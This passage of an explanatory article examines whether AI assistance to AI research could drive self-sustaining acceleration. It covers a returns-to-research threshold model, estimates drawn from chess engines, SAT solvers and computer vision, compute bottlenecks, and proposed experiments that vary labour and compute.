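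The three chess rows differ only in how they convert rating points to compute, and this difference alone changes the forecast sixfold. The chess estimate also largely measures the return on machine time, whereas the model holds compute fixed.

### Whether feedback was strong enough in 2026

Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors approached the question differently in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026). They asked whether AI already helps AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or compute. In their model, this happens when

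$$r \times u \times 6.5 > 1$$

In this formula, u is the proportional rise in research productivity for each point of AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The 6.5 converts algorithmic efficiency into points on that index. They took r to be 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both grown about threefold a year. One extra point of capability then has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, they estimated that the actual figure had been about 9% since the launch of coding agents and was rising.

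The conclusion depends heavily on r. With the chess estimate, the required figure rises to 19%, and acceleration looks further away. It falls to 11% with the computer vision estimate and to 4% with the SAT solving estimate, which AI would have passed already. The choice of AI data matters as much. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, as in Epoch AI's broader estimate, and research inputs still grew threefold, r would be about 2.1 and the required figure about 7%. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding work by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If that means research inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year, r would be lower.

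AI research also consists of different tasks with different values of r. Cunningham and his co-authors consider a system with two necessary parts, where AI helps to improve only one. If each part uses half of the compute, making one infinitely efficient only doubles the efficiency of the whole. Progress would then speed up briefly and slow down again. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. Results are also easy to check for chess engines and SAT solvers, so fast progress there could be a misleading sign of what AI can do for the harder parts of AI research.

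Two of the paper's co-authors, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), called the calibration "very loose" and meant it as a first draft. They found no overwhelming evidence for any bottleneck and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The pace of progress may not settle the question either. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), AI progress can be rapid without being self-reinforcing, and can become self-reinforcing before anyone sees it accelerate.

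### Direct experiments

Because historical data leave so much open, some researchers want AI companies to run experiments. The most direct experiment proposed in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* would randomly vary how much labour and compute research teams get. If doubling either a team's researchers or its compute raised output by only 10%, but doubling both raised it by 100%, extra researchers would be of little use without extra compute. AI systems that took over the research on a fixed stock of chips would then soon run short of compute for experiments. If doubling the researchers alone raised output by 80%, a shortage of compute would matter much less. An earlier attempt to estimate how well labour can substitute for compute, using changes in their relative prices, was inconclusive.

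Such experiments are expensive, so the paper also suggests giving teams extra AI labour instead of extra people. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both, although their answers would be guesses. Other tests would measure algorithmic efficiency at several scales. Testing whether small-scale results hold for the largest models takes as much compute as the largest training runs, which only a few companies can afford.

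Stockfish's developers could cheaply practise this kind of experiment by randomly varying how much testing they do each month. This would remove the main weakness in the chess estimate, which is that progress may itself attract more testing.

A short experiment would still miss half of what r measures. Over a few months, it can show how much faster a team works with more researchers or compute, but not how much harder the next improvements will be after software has become a thousand times as efficient. Forecasters still need long records to estimate that, and the longest come from fields such as chess, SAT solving and factoring.
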